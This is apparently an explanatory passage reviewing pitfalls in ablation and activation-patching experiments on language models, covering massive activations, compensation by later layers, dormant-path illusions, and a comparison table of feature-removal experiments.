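Experimenters often remove the neurons at the top of a ranking. One control is to remove the same number from the bottom. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) tried this in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They ranked the 768 entries of each word's vector in a multilingual version of Google's BERT by how much each entry seemed to encode grammatical properties, such as tense or gender. In some cases, zeroing entries from the bottom worked better than zeroing entries from the top.

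They also found that a ranking can be good at locating information without identifying what the model uses. The ranking method that generally gave the most accurate probes did worse than the others when they changed the top-ranked entries and checked how the model's predictions changed.

Zeroing entries was often a poor test of whether the model used them. The researchers could usually set 200 to 400 of the 768 entries to zero, depending on the layer, without changing the output. For Spanish gender, zeroing the top 50 entries in one layer made only 1% of predictions wrong. Shifting the same 50 towards their averages for the other gender made 49% wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender.

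The shift moved the top entry by eight times the difference between the averages, so it shows what effect these entries can have rather than how much effect they normally have. Still, an ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature.

### Huge activations that the model needs

A feature can dominate a model's activity without doing harm. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, a short text produces about 40,000 values in a layer, and at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

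These values carry very little information about the text. They always occur in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Over 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of only 141.

The team changed the massive values in the layer where they first appear and measured average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

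| Massive values | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 68.94% | 71.92% |

Massive activations are a few values in a model's hidden states that are far larger than the rest. Setting them to zero reduces the models to roughly the level of guessing, although zeroing the same number of ordinary values does no harm. Setting the massive activations to their mean values changes almost nothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as constants that draw attention towards the tokens where they occur.

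A search for the largest activations unrelated to a question would rank these values first, and removing them would severely damage the model's performance. Zeroing a value tests whether the model depends on it at all, while fixing it at its mean tests whether the model depends on how it varies from text to text. If zeroing a supposedly distracting feature changes the answers, but fixing it at its average over ordinary text does not, the change probably comes from losing a constant rather than from removing a distraction.

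*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later traced the massive values to a single entry in the input to one feed-forward layer. When this entry passes a certain level, the layer produces them. These values can be essential to the model and still cause hardware problems. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how they grew too large for a common 16-bit number format in Gemma 3 and turned into infinities.

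### Later layers can hide an effect

When an ablation changes little, later layers may have compensated for it. *The Hydra Effect* reports this in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one layer at a time and measured the logit of the model's original top answer. For attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this recovery came from later attention layers that contributed more than usual. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less after the ablation.

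Suppose a verse feature directly adds 2 to the logit of 9.11, and later layers restore 70% of this after the feature is removed. The logit then falls by only 0.6, and the wrong answer may survive even though the feature contributed to it. To detect this, an experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding the outputs of all other components at their original values. This measures the *direct effect* of 2, whereas an ordinary ablation measures the *total effect* of 0.6. The 70% figure comes from removing whole attention layers, so later layers could restore a quite different share after the removal of a single feature.

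Layers also counteract each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, a layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's. When they removed the earlier layer's output, the next layer often switched to pushing in the direction of the removed output, most strongly in early layers.

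In Llama 3.1 8B, these corrections were most common on tokens such as numbers, dates, punctuation and line breaks. The most corrected tokens averaged more than 11 corrections each, compared with fewer than 8 for words such as "sustainability". Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones, though they did not test this. If they are right, some verse neurons that fire on 9.11 may represent candidates that the next layer will remove, which would be another reason not to infer a neuron's influence from its activity.

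### Patching can open a dormant path

Intervening on a direction can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network whose output always equals its input. The network has three hidden units, A, B and C, and its output is 2B + C. Unit A holds the input but connects to nothing. Unit B is always zero, although changing it would affect the output. Unit C passes the input on.

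We can also patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 along the direction that combines A and B equally. The last row of the table shows the result of applying the formula for projecting out a direction to the same network.

| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Input 1, direction projected out | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

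Only C carries the input to the output. The patch makes the direction appear to do so because it changes the output to 5, but it does this by using the difference in A to switch on B, which is dormant in normal use. Projecting out the direction is just as misleading, because the output drops to 0, as it would if the experimenter had removed C.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave someone a bottle of milk. It names Mary as the recipient, partly by tracking which name came first. The team trained a direction to change this information in a feed-forward layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task. Patching along that direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. After they removed the part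 of the direction that can't influence the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Removing its disconnected part, which later layers cannot read, lowered its effect from 140.7% to 127.5%. The two controls are therefore patching the whole component and patching only the part of the direction that later layers can read.

The interpretation is disputed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion also covers sensible explanations, and that the examples found in practice result from how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated their directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a learned patch can activate a dormant path without being unusually large, because the change along one direction is never larger than the full difference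 between the two runs. Checking the size of a patch therefore cannot replace the other controls.

SWEET, the projection of language directions and the edit to hiring decisions are less exposed to this problem because their directions come from differences between average activations, not from training a direction to change the output.

### The experiments side by side

The table gives one main result for each experiment. Accuracy is the measure unless the last column says otherwise.

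| Target | Intervention | How the team chose it | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible verses | Zero 500 neurons | Written descriptions | Random neurons | 55% → 76% |
| Distractors (SWEET) | Edit the weights of many neurons and heads | Runs with and without distractors | Four ways to shorten reasoning; original problems | 53.7% → 65.5% with distractors |
| Heads that plan calculations | Remove a few heads | Patching | Less distracting clauses | Collapse on ordinary problems |
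| Repeated words | Zero 2–4% of heads | Trained masks | Random heads; no distracting sentence | 60.7% → 64.5% with distracting sentence |
| Inert words | Suppress one word of the prompt | Influence and the model's judgement | Random, load-bearing and other inert words | 72.3% → 81.2% (Qwen, GSM8K) |
| Dataset shortcuts | Zero 5–40% of one layer's neurons | Attribution and a search on ten questions | Random neurons; new questions | 70.5% → 78.1% (Llama 2, BoolQ) |
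| Memorized test questions | Replace about 5,000 neurons' activations | Contaminated against clean models | Clean models; random neurons | 80.0% → 30.2%, as intended |
| Language of the problem | Weaken up to ten directions | Averages for each language, then a search over strengths | Different strengths; language of the reply | Gains of 0.5–3.5 points on MGSM |
| No named feature (LASER) | Delete most of one weight matrix | Search on 20% of the questions | New questions; deleting the large components instead | 13.1% → 24.0% (GPT-J, CounterFact) |
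| Gender in biographies (SHIFT) | Zero 55 SAE features | A person's judgement | Random features; neurons; balanced training | 61.9% → 88.5% (Pythia) |
| Race and gender in hiring | Fix directions at a midpoint | Differences between groups | MMLU; overall interview rate | Bias below 2.5 points |
| "Reasoning" features | Amplify one of three features | Activity on reasoning text | Inserted words and counterexamples for the label | 37.9% → 13.6–33.3% (GPQA) |
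| "Uncertainty" feature | Amplify one feature | Activity around words such as "wait", then a search | Two other tests | 53.3% → 66.7% (AIME) |

Where teams removed random neurons, heads or features, accuracy stayed about the same or fell, so random damage is a poor explanation for the gains in those experiments. But LASER shows that searching for helpful damage can succeed without identifying any feature. None of the experiments that removed neurons, heads or directions appears to have used a control that was equally active on the test questions. The experiment on inert words came closest, by comparing each suppressed word with other words in the same prompt.

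The experiments differ most in how much accuracy influenced the choice of what to remove. SHIFT relied on a person's judgement and never used the balanced test set, and Monitor selected the verse neurons by their descriptions. The dataset neurons, the language directions and LASER's truncations were all chosen by searching for higher scores. A gain in accuracy is better evidence that the labelled concept was causing errors when the label determined what was removed, provided that the label is accurate. Labels for gender and race are easier to verify than labels for Bible verses, and the dataset neurons have no label.

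Some teams also checked more thoroughly than others for damage elsewhere. Removing the shared repetition heads lowered the score by 2.3 points when there was no distracting sentence, and SWEET lowered Qwen3-4B's score on competition problems without distractors. The Bible-verse ablation produced the largest gain of any experiment on neurons, but its published test includes no comparison where the longer decimal is the larger number.
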